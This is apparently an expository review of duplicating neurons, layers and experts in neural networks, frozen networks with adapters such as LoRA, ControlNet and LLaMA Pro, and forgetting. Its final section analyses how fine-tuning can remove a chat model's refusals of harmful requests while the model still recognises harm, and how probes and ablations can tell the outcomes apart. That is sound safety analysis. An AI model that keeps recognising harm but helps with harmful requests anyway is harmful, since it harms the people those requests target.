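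*Energy-Aware Neural Architecture Optimization with Fast Splitting Steepest Descent* (2019) describes this as turning a minimum of the small network into a saddle point of the larger one. At a saddle point, the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. In this example, it rises if both copies move the same way and falls if they move apart.

Exact copies would still stay at zero, because neither has a gradient there, but a tiny difference between the copies is enough to move them away from zero. Near θ = 0, each gradient step multiplies the distance between them by about 1 + 0.047η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1, a distance of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 100 steps.

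### The splitting matrix

Liu, Wu and Wang (2019), in *Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures*, derived a general test for whether copying a neuron can help in this way. Let Φ be the loss as a function of the neuron's output. For a neuron with one adjustable weight θ, the test uses

S = E[Φ′(σ) σ″(θ)]

The first factor is the rate at which the loss changes as the output rises. The second measures how the output curves as the weight changes. The ordinary curvature of the loss has an additional term:

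L″ = S + E[Φ″(σ) σ′(θ)²]

This term reflects the slope of the neuron's output, and it matters when a single neuron moves. When two equal copies move in opposite directions, the effects of the slope cancel and only the effects of the curvature remain, so whether a small split helps depends only on S.

In the bump example, Φ′ is 2 × (0.135 − 0.25) = −0.229 at both points, and σ″ is (2² − 1) × 0.135 = 0.406. Their product gives S = −0.093. The additional term is 2 × (2 × 0.135)² = 0.147, so the single unit's curvature is about +0.053. The single unit is stable because this curvature is positive, but two copies can reduce the loss by moving apart because S is negative. Moving them by ε in opposite directions changes the loss by about ½Sε². For ε = 0.1 this is −0.0005, which matches the fall calculated above.

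The sign of S depends on the task. If the unit had to output 0.1 at both points, its output at θ = 0 would already be too high, and moving the copies apart would raise it further, so S would be +0.029. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) notes that gradient descent pushes slightly separated copies back to the original neuron in such cases. The effect resembles gene conversion between paralogs. Noise breaks the exact symmetry but doesn't guarantee that the copies will diverge.

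A neuron with many weights has a table of such values, called the splitting matrix. If its most negative eigenvalue is λ, the matching eigenvector gives the best direction in which to separate the copies, and a small split of size ε lowers the loss by ½ε²|λ|. Liu and colleagues prove that, for small moves, no larger number of copies does better than two of equal weight. They also prove that the effects of splitting several neurons add up. A developer can therefore test each neuron separately and copy only those whose splitting would lower the loss most.

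Liu and colleagues used the test to grow networks, training each one until it stopped improving and then splitting the most promising neurons. A network grown this way to recognize spoken keywords reached 95.4 per cent accuracy with 283,000 weights, compared with 94.9 per cent for the best earlier design, which had 414,000. On small photographs, grown networks were also more accurate than networks made by removing neurons from larger ones until they reached a similar size.

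In the photograph experiments, the researchers also reset the grown networks to random weights and trained them again. These networks did about as well as, or better than, the ones that had kept their weights. Splitting therefore seems to have helped here mainly by changing the number and arrangement of neurons, and much less through the weights the copies inherited from their originals.

### Two tasks that need a gate

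Copies can't resolve every conflict, even if they start out different. Suppose a network averages two linear units, w₁x and w₂x, and receives the input x = 1 in two tasks. Task A requires an output of +1 and task B an output of −1. The network's output is

(w₁ + w₂)/2

which a single unit could produce just as well, so the second unit doesn't help. As in the earlier example with one weight, training on both tasks equally brings the output to zero. The splitting test gives S = 0, because the output of a linear unit has no curvature.

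Curved units wouldn't solve the problem either, because if the inputs contain no information about the task, the network must return the same output for the same input in both tasks. If a gate uses the first copy for task A and the second for task B, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 give no error on either task. The bump example needed no gate because its inputs, 2 and −2, already differed. In yeast, the separate promoters of *GAL1* and *GAL3* act as such a gate.

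### Copying the layers where tasks conflict

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recon*, applied this idea to networks that learn several tasks at once. For each shared layer, they calculated the cosine of the angle between the gradients of every pair of tasks. A negative cosine means the tasks conflict. They trained the shared network for a quarter of its usual training, counted how often the cosine in each layer fell below a chosen threshold, and gave each task its own version of the layers with the highest counts. They then trained the modified network from scratch. The task determines which version of a layer the network uses, so the design has a gate from the start.

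In one test, each image contained a handwritten digit and an item of clothing, and the network had to classify both. The table shows the accuracy on each task and the size of the model. CAGrad is an existing method that adjusts conflicting gradients before each training step.

| Network | Easier task | Harder task | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 98.37% | 89.63% | 85.6 MB |
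| Shared network with CAGrad | 97.47% | 88.85% | 42.8 MB |
| The same, with the worst layers separated | 98.28% | 89.65% | 43.4 MB |
| The same, with random layers separated (three runs) | 94.62–97.60% | 64.39–87.68% | 73.0–83.6 MB |

Separating the right layers performed almost as well as using two full networks, at about half the size. Separating the same number of random layers did worse on the harder task than separating none, even though it added far more weights, so the extra weights don't explain the improvement. Some sharing also seems to help both tasks, since performance fell when Shi and colleagues also separated layers with only very mild conflicts.

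The benefit varied between tasks. On street scenes, separating the worst layers cut the relative error in estimating distance from 116 to 43, compared with 30 for a separate network. Separating them hardly changed the accuracy of labelling objects, which was already close to that of a separate network. Across five datasets, the researchers made between 0.3 and 13 per cent of the shared weights task-specific.

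This resembles escape from adaptive conflict. Shi and colleagues also prove that, if the gradients meet a certain condition, one small training step after copying a layer lowers the total loss more than the same step in the shared layer. But in their experiments, they retrained every network from scratch and used data from all the tasks throughout training. The results show where separate layers help, but not whether a copy of a trained layer would preserve an old task while the network learns a new one.

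### Copying feed-forward layers into experts

Developers of language models copy much larger parts when they convert an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. In such a model, several feed-forward (MLP) layers, called experts, replace one. A gate called a router sends each token to only a few experts, so the model can have many more weights without a matching increase in computation. Upcycling means creating the experts from a trained model's layers.

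The simplest version copies the same feed-forward layer into every expert. *Marco-MoE* (2026) argues that this discourages specialization, because identical experts start with the same gradients. But the gradients are the same only if the router also treats the experts alike. A router with random weights sends them different tokens, which gives them different gradients. Still, the router gets little training signal to favor one expert over another until their outputs differ.

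*Drop-Upcycling* (2025) replaces a random part of each copied expert's weights with new random values that have the same statistics as the old ones. The experts then differ from the start but keep some of what the original layer had learned. The method is like a burst of mutation right after gene duplication, and it has a similar drawback in that it loses part of the original model's knowledge, as *DivMoE* (2026) points out.

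Re-initializing part of each copy may not be enough when there are many copies. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes an expansion from 20 experts to 460, in which each original expert had 23 clones. The developers re-initialized half of the internal positions in each clone, but clones of the same expert were still so similar that the router had little early signal for choosing between them. A clone that the router rarely chooses also gets little training and may never specialize. The developers therefore had the router choose partly at random early in training, so that every clone stayed in use long enough to do so.

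Many recent models use many small experts, so a copy of the whole layer would be too big to serve as one expert. *Marco-MoE* first cuts the original layer into slices. A feed-forward layer adds up the contributions of its internal neurons, so when all the slices are active, their outputs add up to exactly the original output. If a router gives each of eight slices a weight of one eighth, the model has to multiply the result by eight to recover that output. The developers then expand the slices into a larger set of experts, using Drop-Upcycling to make them differ. But *DivMoE* reports that Drop-Upcycling collapses when applied to small experts, so the method's success probably depends on details of the setup.

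Other methods give the experts differences that are not purely random. *SPRI* (2026) decomposes the original weights and starts different experts from different parts. *DivMoE* takes its experts from several models already trained on different subjects, so the experts differ in useful ways before they share a network.

It is harder to show that upcycled experts have gained different functions. *Router Upcycling* (2025) compares experts by the cosine similarity of their outputs, which is 1 if the outputs point in the same direction. With several routers instead of one, the outputs were less similar than with plain upcycling in every layer. This shows that the experts diverged, but random damage would also make their outputs less similar. To identify separate functions, researchers would have to remove individual experts and test which abilities get worse.

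Upcycling also doesn't reserve a copy for the old function, because all the experts normally keep training. Developers can preserve that function by freezing one copy, as the methods in the next section do.

### Duplication in evolved programs and in brains

Exact copies can diverge if they change through mutation, because a random change can affect one and not the other. In work published in 1998 and 2000, Calabretta and colleagues evolved neural networks that controlled robots, with and without a mutation that duplicates a module of the network. *Gene Duplications Drive the Evolution of Complex Traits and Regulation* (Lalejini, Wiser and Ofria, 2017) reports that the modules became more specialized when duplication was possible.

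Duplication lengthens the genome, adds many mutations in one place and repeats existing information. To find out why it helps, Lalejini and colleagues separated these effects in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Programs that performed certain logical operations could copy themselves faster. In two of the three environments, the rewarded operations kept changing, so the programs also had to regulate which ones they performed.

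The researchers compared mutations that inserted an exact copy of a stretch of code, the same instructions in scrambled order, random instructions or blank ones. Another kind scattered random instructions across the whole program. They ran 100 populations with each kind of mutation in each environment. Only exact and scrambled copies led to better programs than ordinary mutation, and exact copies did better than scrambled ones.

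Copying code thus helped in these experiments mostly because of the information the copy contained. Blank code, the equivalent of spare capacity, gave no measurable advantage. Lalejini and colleagues didn't establish whether the duplicated code later divided the old functions or gained new ones.

*EIGEN* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2018) added a duplication step to an evolutionary search for image classifiers, which let the search repeat whole blocks of layers. It found a network with 78.1 per cent accuracy on a set of small photographs in 120 hours of processor time, whereas an earlier search had needed more than 65,000 hours to reach 77.0 per cent. But the new search also discarded weak networks early and trained the others to imitate a stronger one, so it is unclear how much duplication contributed to the result.

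In animals, a duplicate neural circuit uses energy and may interfere with the original. Seoane (2020), in *Fate of Duplicated Neural Structures*, discusses human language as an example. Newborns seem to have similar language circuits in both halves of the brain, but usually only one side develops into the full adult network. Adults with more symmetrical language circuits have language disorders more often, which might mean that the two sides interfere with each other. This is a correlation, so the disorder could instead cause the symmetry, or something else could cause both.

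Children who lose the language areas on one side of the brain can often develop them in the corresponding places on the other side, and they do so more easily the younger they are. Seoane infers that the unused side must retain some blueprint of the missing circuits. A copied neuron differs in that it already has the trained weights of the original.

### Neurons that divide, die or become dormant

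Most copying methods leave the developer to decide what to copy and when. Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, instead gave each neuron a supply of an imaginary nutrient that determines whether it divides or dies. The same fixed amount of nutrient passes through every layer, from the outputs back to the inputs. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons below it in proportion to how much it uses them. After every 100 training steps, neurons with too little nutrient die and those with the most may divide. The rule depends only on activations and weights, while ordinary training continues to reduce the loss.

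A setting called the inheritance ratio determines how much a new neuron takes from its parent. At a ratio of 1, the new neuron is a noisy copy that takes half of the parent's outgoing weights, much as in *Net2Net*. At 0, it starts with random incoming weights and no outgoing ones.

Jin and Li tested the rule on a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The network first learned 500 tasks drawn from five kinds of images. In the next 1,500 tasks, digits and letters were common, old Japanese characters appeared in one task out of 20, and the other two kinds did not appear. Jin and Li switched on the rule at the start of this second phase, with an inheritance ratio of 0.5 and a budget small enough to make the network shrink.

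They also tested a version with dormancy, which switches off pretrained neurons that would have died and stores them unchanged. A dormant neuron becomes active again when its estimated share of the nutrient is large enough. The table compares the shrunken networks with the same pretrained network after ordinary training, for a budget of 50. SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches of data.

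| Training method | Starved neurons | Computation | Common content | Rare content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Die | 24% | +1.0 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Adam | Become dormant | 31% | +1.0 points | +5.4 points |
| SGD | Die | 31% | No clear change | −5.0 points |
| SGD | Become dormant | 39% | No clear change | −2.8 points |

Dormancy preserved more of the rare content with both training methods. With Adam, a task with the rare characters woke 122 to 151 neurons, while a task with common content woke at most 8. The rule therefore acted partly as a gate, although it had no information about which task was running. Dormancy reduced computation but not storage, because the network still had to keep every dormant neuron. Many woken neurons soon fell below the survival threshold again.

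To test whether the choice of neurons mattered, Jin and Li repeated the runs with the same number of deaths and divisions at the same times, but chose the neurons at random. Random choice eliminated the improvement on common content with Adam, but did nearly as well as the nutrient rule with SGD. In another experiment, with networks trained from scratch on recurring content, random replacement achieved most of the gain even with Adam whenever new neurons inherited from a parent.

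Inheritance sometimes lowered accuracy. When every task shuffled the pixels in a new order, accuracy after 200 tasks with Adam was 94.5 per cent with no inheritance, 93.4 per cent with a ratio of 0.5 and 90.8 per cent with a ratio of 1. The offspring couldn't use what their parents had learned about the old pixel positions, but in Avida existing code remained useful for building new operations. A copy has an advantage over a blank component only if the new task can use part of what the original learned.

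Many of the copies also failed to diverge. With SGD and an inheritance ratio of 1, 36 per cent of the established neurons in the second layer and 42 per cent in the third responded almost identically to another neuron, although each had started with some noise. With Adam, the share was at most 9 per cent. Adam enlarges steps when gradients are small, which might help slightly different copies to separate, but Jin and Li have not tested an explanation. Combining the weights of two parents reduced the share of near-duplicates to at most 9 per cent with either SGD or Adam.

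These experiments used small networks and simple greyscale images, with five runs per comparison. The ordinary network was a weak baseline under Adam, because more than 90 per cent of the neurons in two of its three layers were inactive late in the second phase. With SGD, the ordinary network left fewer neurons unused and was harder to improve on. A network trained from scratch with SGD at the reduced size kept more of the rare content than one that had shrunk to that size, though it did worse on the common content. Whether the nutrient rule would help a large language model depends partly on whether such models leave neurons unused in the same way, which Jin and Li did not test.

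## Frozen networks with trainable additions

A developer can reserve one copy for the old function by freezing it, which means keeping its weights fixed during training. Training on the new task then changes only newly added weights. The methods differ in what they add, where they connect it and whether the old network can still work without the addition.

### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) introduced an early version in *Progressive Neural Networks*. They trained an ordinary network, which they called a column, on one task and froze it. For the next task they added a second column with random weights. Each layer of the new column receives the output of the layer below it in both columns:

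hᵢ = f(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Uᵢgᵢ₋₁)

Here h is the activity in the new column, g is the activity in the frozen one, and f sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts only W and U. With more columns, the formula has a U term for each earlier column. Connections between columns run only from old to new, so the new column can use what the old one computes but can't affect it.

The researchers tested the design on altered versions of the video game Pong, on other Atari games and on three-dimensional mazes. The table gives the average score during training on a new task, as a percentage of the score for a single network that learned the task from scratch.

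| Method | Pong versions | Atari games | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only the output layer | 35 | 41 | 88 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 181 | 133 | 235 |
| New column beside a frozen random column | 134 | 96 | 185 |
| New column beside a frozen trained column | 209 | 132 | 491 |

Keeping the old network intact thus didn't slow the learning of new tasks. The progressive network's large advantage in the mazes came from a few of them, since its median was 115, compared with 112 for full fine-tuning. Some of its gain over a single network didn't come from earlier learning, because even a frozen column of random weights helped with Pong and the mazes.

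Old features could also hinder learning. In the Atari games, results were worst when the new column relied completely on the frozen columns for visual features, and best when it added new features to the old ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that ready-made features may lead training quickly to a mediocre solution.

### A locked copy and a trainable copy

The new column in a progressive network starts with random weights, so it is not a duplicate. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which does use a copy. It lets users of Stable Diffusion, a network that generates pictures from written descriptions, also supply a sketch, a depth map or a human pose. ControlNet locks the original network and trains a copy of its first half and middle block.

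If an original block with weights Θ turns an input x into F(x; Θ), the combined block computes

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

where c is the user's sketch in numerical form and Θ_c are the weights of the copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are small connecting layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at first, and the network produces exactly the same pictures as before.

A connecting layer whose weights start at zero can still learn. Suppose the copy's output is a, the connecting weight is z, and the loss changes at rate e with respect to their product za. The gradient for z is ea, which isn't zero, so z changes in the first step. The gradient for the copy's own weights contains the factor z, so they start to change only after z has moved away from zero. Two trainable copies can remain identical indefinitely, as copied neurons do, but here only one of them is trained,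 so nothing keeps them identical.

The gradual start also protects the copy. When Zhang and colleagues gave the connecting layers random weights instead of zeros, performance fell to about the level of a simpler version that replaced each copied block with a single new layer. They infer that the early noise destroyed what the copy had inherited. The simpler version handled detailed written descriptions but failed when the description was missing or vague, which suggests that the inherited weights helped the copy interpret the sketch. The difference was smaller when 12 people ranked results from five methods on a scale from 1 to 5, with ControlNet scoring 4.22 for picture quality and the simpler version 3.93.

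A copy that already works needs relatively little new data. The researchers trained a ControlNet on 200,000 depth maps in five days on one graphics card. When people tried to tell its pictures from those of an industrial model trained on more than 12 million images, they were right only 52 per cent of the time. Developers still use the design, for instance to generate thermal images in *Text2Thermal* (2026).

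ControlNet follows Ohno's account of duplication quite closely, but it avoids Ohno's dilemma because the loss directs the trainable copy towards the new task from the start.

### Extra blocks in a language model

*LLaMA Pro* (2024) applies the same idea to the depth of a language model. LLaMA2-7B has 32 blocks in sequence, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. A block adds the outputs of both parts to its input and passes on the sum. The developers copied every fourth block, placed each copy right after its original and set the last weight matrix in both parts of the copy to zero. Each new block therefore passes its input on unchanged, so the 40-block model initially behaves exactly like the old one.

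They then trained only the eight new blocks, with about a billion weights, on 80 billion tokens of computer code and mathematics. The model went from solving 13.1 per cent of the problems on one programming test to solving 28.7 per cent. Its average on five tests of general language ability rose slightly, from 58.3 to 58.6. CodeLLaMA-7B, a version of the same model trained on code without freezing, solved 33.5 per cent of the programming problems but averaged only 46.7 on the language tests. But it had trained on 500 billion tokens, so longer training may explain part of its greater forgetting.

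### Low-rank adapters

An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen network. The most common kind comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. It was mainly meant to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning GPT-3 separately for each use would have meant storing 175 billion weights every time.

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and learns a correction to it:

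W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain

2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072

weights, or 0.78 per cent as many. (In practice, developers also multiply BA by a constant.) For an input x, A computes 16 numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output. Whatever the input, this change is a mixture of the same 16 directions out of a possible 4,096.

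Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the adapter has no effect at first. If both started at zero, each would have a zero gradient because the other was zero, and neither would ever change.

### What freezing guarantees

Freezing guarantees that the network gives exactly its old outputs for every input, including untested ones, whenever all the additions are off. Penalties and replay can't guarantee this. The guarantee lasts only as long as the old weights stay frozen. *LLaMA Pro* later fine-tuned all 40 blocks to make a chat assistant, so removing the new blocks from that assistant wouldn't restore LLaMA2-7B.

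Freezing the old weights does not by itself preserve performance on old tasks while an addition is switched on, and where the addition acts can matter more. In the earlier example with two weights, task A needs θ₁ = 1 and task B needs θ₁ + θ₂ = −1. Suppose a developer freezes the weights at (1, 0) after training on A and adds a trainable correction to each. Training on B moves both corrections to −1, so the effective weights are (0, −1) and A's loss is 0.5, the same as after plain fine-tuning. Switching the corrections off returns A's loss to zero but raises B's to 2. If only θ₂ had a correction, training would end at (1, −2), which solves both tasks.

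Progressive networks avoid this problem because each old column has its own output, and the new columns don't feed into it. But ControlNet, extra blocks and low-rank adapters all feed into the old network's computation. In *LLaMA Pro*, an additional experiment with legal texts as the new data shows how much this can matter. The original model's score comes from the paper's main comparison.

| Method | General language tests | Law test |
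|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3 | not given |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.0 | 70.6 |
| Low-rank adapter, rank 1,024 | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| Eight new blocks, spread through the model | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| Eight new blocks after the last old one | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Eight new blocks before the first old one | 29.4 | 0.8 |

With the new blocks at the start, the model did little better than guessing on the language tests, probably because its old blocks were receiving inputs unlike any they had learned to process. Even the best arrangement, with eight new blocks spread through the model, scored lower than the original on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and one of the five language tests (41.7 compared with 46.9). Full fine-tuning scored 41.1, so freezing the old blocks prevented little of the loss on this test. When the developers added blocks for code and mathematics to another model, Mistral-7B, its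 MMLU score fell from 62.7 to 60.6.

The changes can also be small. The developers used general questions to compare LLaMA2-7B with the version expanded for code and mathematics. They classed 92.6 per cent of the answer tokens as unshifted, 6.8 per cent as marginal and 0.7 per cent as clearly shifted.

### The dispute over low-rank adapters

An active adapter can disturb old abilities, so researchers have tested whether it does so less than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning but also learned less. They trained LLaMA2-7B on code and on mathematics, using both raw text and question-and-answer pairs, and measured forgetting on three tests of common sense and school science.

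After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 per cent of programming problems and the best adapter, with rank 256, solved 22.4 per cent. On tests of old abilities, the adapter kept a score of 61.7, while the fully fine-tuned model fell to 54.5. When the models were trained on questions and answers about code instead, the rank-256 adapter solved as many problems as the fully fine-tuned model and still forgot less.

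The adapters compared less well with full fine-tuning in mathematics. After training on raw mathematical text, the best adapter solved 20.3 per cent of the test problems and the fully fine-tuned model solved 29.3 per cent, though both had forgotten almost the same small amount. Biderman and colleagues conclude that LoRA may offer the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

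Marek and colleagues mainly studied replay and spare capacity, but they also included LoRA in one comparison, where it learned less and forgot more. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Biderman and colleagues | Marek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of model | 7 billion weights | 205 million weights |
| New data | Code or mathematics, 73 million to 20 billion tokens | Mathematics, 10 million tokens |
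| Learning rate | The best for each method | 0.00001 for every method |
| End of training | After a set amount of data | When the validation loss began to rise |
| Measure of forgetting | Three tests of ability | Loss on pretraining text |

The learning rate is probably the most important difference. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learns best at about ten times the rate that suits full fine-tuning, usually between 0.00005 and 0.0005. A rate of 0.00001 may be too low for LoRA, which would explain why it learned less. The greater forgetting is harder to explain, since low rates usually reduce forgetting. The adapter may have improved so slowly that it trained for many more steps before the stopping rule ended the run. Marek and colleagues also used mathematical text, where LoRA had the least advantage in the earlier study. Their result shows that learning less doesn't ensure forgetting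 less, but it is weak evidence about adapters trained at a suitable rate.

Comparing each method only at the learning rate at which it learns most also introduces a bias, because a model may learn nearly as much at a slightly lower rate and forget far less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the finding of Biderman and colleagues when it compared methods this way. When it tested a range of rates, however, some fully fine-tuned version always learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

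Other comparisons hold the amount of learning constant. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights learned new facts equally well with full fine-tuning and LoRA, and forgot similar amounts. On medical questions, for example, full fine-tuning made it forget 46.5 per cent of what it had known, and LoRA 50.4 per cent. But in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) matched the two methods' performance on six classification tasks with a smaller model, RoBERTa, and LoRA usually forgot less.

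Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the choice of learning rate helps explain why the results vary so much. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* compares six kinds of adapter and finds that plain LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three it forgot most, because the selected learning rate was unusually high. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* measures learning but not forgetting, on a task of recognizing unsafe prompts. LoRA scored 2.1 points below full fine-tuning at the rates chosen in advance. Cutting both rates to a quarter of those values improved LoRA by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning by 0.2, so a poor choice of rate could account for the whole difference.

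LoRA therefore doesn't reliably forget less than full fine-tuning when both are well tuned. A low rank restricts how the weights can change, which often reduces both forgetting and learning, but it doesn't specifically protect what the network learned before. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds that protection with a penalty similar to elastic weight consolidation, which recovers about 4 percentage points on old tasks compared with plain LoRA.

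### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for the part of an adapter that causes the forgetting. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of terms

σuvᵀ

Each term measures how much of the input lies along a direction v and adds that amount, multiplied by a strength σ, to the output along a direction u. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the strong directions the model already had. LoRA often added strong new ones, called intruder dimensions. A direction counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every direction in the original matrix falls below a chosen threshold.

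A new direction can be nearly perpendicular to each of the original directions even when they already span the whole space. For example, a direction spread equally over 4,096 perpendicular ones has a cosine of only 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Among RoBERTa models trained at different learning rates, those with more intruders forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.59 for the LLaMA2-7B models. To test whether the intruders caused the forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In one LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30 per cent of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1 per cent. Weakening original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse, so the benefit didn't come from just making the matrix smaller.

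This is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting, though two-thirds of it remained in that example. It also suggests that the new task needs the new direction but not all of its strength. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) also connects forgetting to the size of the change. In its simplified theoretical model of attention, a low-rank change leaves the old behaviour largely intact until its size, or the number of layers, passes a threshold.

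### Choosing which addition acts

An adapter that is off can't cause forgetting, but then it can't perform the new task either. Someone or something has to decide when to switch it on, and each wrong decision brings back the interference that freezing was meant to prevent. Suppose the old network answers 80 per cent of old questions correctly, but only 50 per cent with an adapter on. If a gate wrongly switches the adapter on for one old question in ten, accuracy is

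0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 per cent

although no old weight has changed.

The simplest gate is a task label that comes with the input. Progressive networks need one to choose which column's output to use, and Rusu and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. A label works well when users naturally supply it, as when someone gives ControlNet a sketch, but less well for a chat assistant, where one message may ask for both a legal summary and a computer program.

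A learned router can make the choice from the input itself, as in the mixtures of experts that developers create by copying layers. But a router trained only on new data gets no training signal to select the old network, because the loss never includes a case in which the old network would have been the right choice. The router needs examples of old inputs, so a retention signal is still necessary, but for training the router rather than protecting the old weights. In the legal experiment in *LLaMA Pro*, a mixture of experts scored 56.6 on the general language tests, 1.7 points below the original model, and 67.3 on the law test, 7.8 points below the model with eight spread-out blocks. These figures reflect the whole design, so they don't isolate the effect of the router's mistakes.

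The third option is to do without a gate. A developer can add BA to W₀ permanently, and the merged model then runs as fast as the original, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes. With two merged adapters, the matrix becomes

W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

and every input for the first task also passes through the second adapter. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured the effect by training RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next. Old tasks deteriorated much faster than with full fine-tuning, at every rank they tried, and fastest at low ranks. Each task had added its own intruder dimensions. The researchers recommend keeping adapters separate.

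However, sequential training doesn't always favour full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, a similar model, forgot 19.9 per cent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 per cent with LoRA. Yet its final average accuracy was higher with full fine-tuning, at 64.5 per cent compared with 59.5 per cent for LoRA, so a low forgetting score doesn't rule out poor learning. Shuttleworth and colleagues also retrained the output layer for each task before testing it, which measures what the rest of the network retained, not whether it can still do the old task without retraining.

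Two additions can work together when a user wants both effects at once. Zhang and colleagues added the outputs of one ControlNet for depth and another for pose, and Stable Diffusion produced images that matched both. Merging is riskier when the additions are for alternative tasks and only one should affect the output at a time.

### Gene regulation and the cost of extra parts

In a genome, gene regulation acts as the gate, as the promoters of *GAL1* and *GAL3* do in yeast. Regulation usually sets an expression level for each paralog rather than silencing one completely, and the products of both are often present in the same cell. It is therefore more like a set of adapters with adjustable strengths than a switch between columns.

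Purifying selection removes mutations that do harm by making a gene active in the wrong tissue, so it tests the gene's regulation against old and new functions together. A router is tested on old and new tasks together only if its developer includes old tasks in the training data.

Freezing is also stricter than purifying selection, which allows harmless and useful mutations. A frozen network can't improve at its old task, even after an addition takes over work that had limited it. Freezing can therefore parallel neofunctionalization, but not escape from adaptive conflict.

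Networks that freeze old weights and add new ones for each task grow as they learn. In a progressive network, each new column needs connections from all the earlier ones. If the connections between two columns take about as many weights as a column, ten columns and the connections between their 45 pairs take 55 times as many weights as one column. Ten separate networks would take only 10 times as many, and one network with nine adapters, each 0.78 per cent of its size, takes 1.07 times as many. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used less and less of their capacity, so much of a progressive network's growth may be unnecessary.

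Trainable additions take up storage, and some also add computing time. An adapter that is off adds none, but the extra blocks in *LLaMA Pro* make the model a quarter deeper and process every token, even for tasks that don't need them. Selection tends to remove bacteria that carry a useless extra gene copy, but a network's loss normally doesn't penalize the number of stored weights, so an unused adapter remains until a developer deletes it.

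## How fine-tuned networks take on new goals and what they keep

Even when no weights are frozen, a network may retain a behaviour that fine-tuning has removed from its outputs. For example, a chat model that no longer refuses harmful requests may have lost the ability to recognize them, or it may still recognize them and help anyway.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

Suppose a network refuses a request whenever the score

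s = ah − b

is above zero. Here h is the network's internal estimate of harm, 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The weight a determines how much harm counts, and b is a general tendency to comply. With a = 3 and b = 1, a harmful request scores 2 and the network refuses it, while a harmless one scores −1 and the network helps.

If fine-tuning then rewards the network for helping with everything, the refusals could stop in four ways. Training may overwrite the function, so that h no longer depends on harm. It may reuse the function with a different weighting. For example, if a falls to 0.5, a harmful request scores −0.5. It may mask the function with a small added change. For example, if b rises from 1 to 4, a harmful request scores −1. Or the network may keep the old function beside a new one and use context to select between them. Then b would rise only for inputs that resemble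 the new training data, and the network would still refuse other harmful requests.

Researchers can distinguish these outcomes in several ways. They can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict h from the network's internal activity. They can retrain the network on a few old examples and measure how fast the refusals return, or try to recover the refusals without retraining, for instance by changing the prompt or undoing part of the weight change. They can also remove components and see which behaviours get worse.

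| Outcome | Probe for harm | Retraining on a few old examples | Recovery without retraining | Removing components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten | Finds nothing | Slow relearning | Only by putting the old weights back | Doesn't restore refusals |
| Reused with changed weighting | Finds it | Fast relearning | By strengthening the old signal | Damages old and new behaviour together |
| Masked | Finds it | Fast relearning | By subtracting the added change | Restores refusals if the addition goes |
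| Selected by context | Finds it | Fast or unnecessary | By changing the context | Can remove one behaviour and leave the other |

The scores also help distinguish reweighting from masking. The gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks from 3 to 0.5 if a falls but stays at 3 if b rises.

Each test can mislead on its own. A probe may find information that the network contains but doesn't use to produce its output. Fast relearning means little without a comparison, because a model that has never refused anything might also learn to refuse from ten examples if it already represents the concept of harm. A real network may also show a mixture of outcomes.

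### Wrappers and strengthened circuits

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. They built some with Tracr, a tool that translates a program into a network's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one task, a network that could count how often one letter occurred in a string had to learn to count another letter. In every string of the new data, the second letter's count was higher than the first's by the same number. The network could therefore get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant, although this would fail on other strings.

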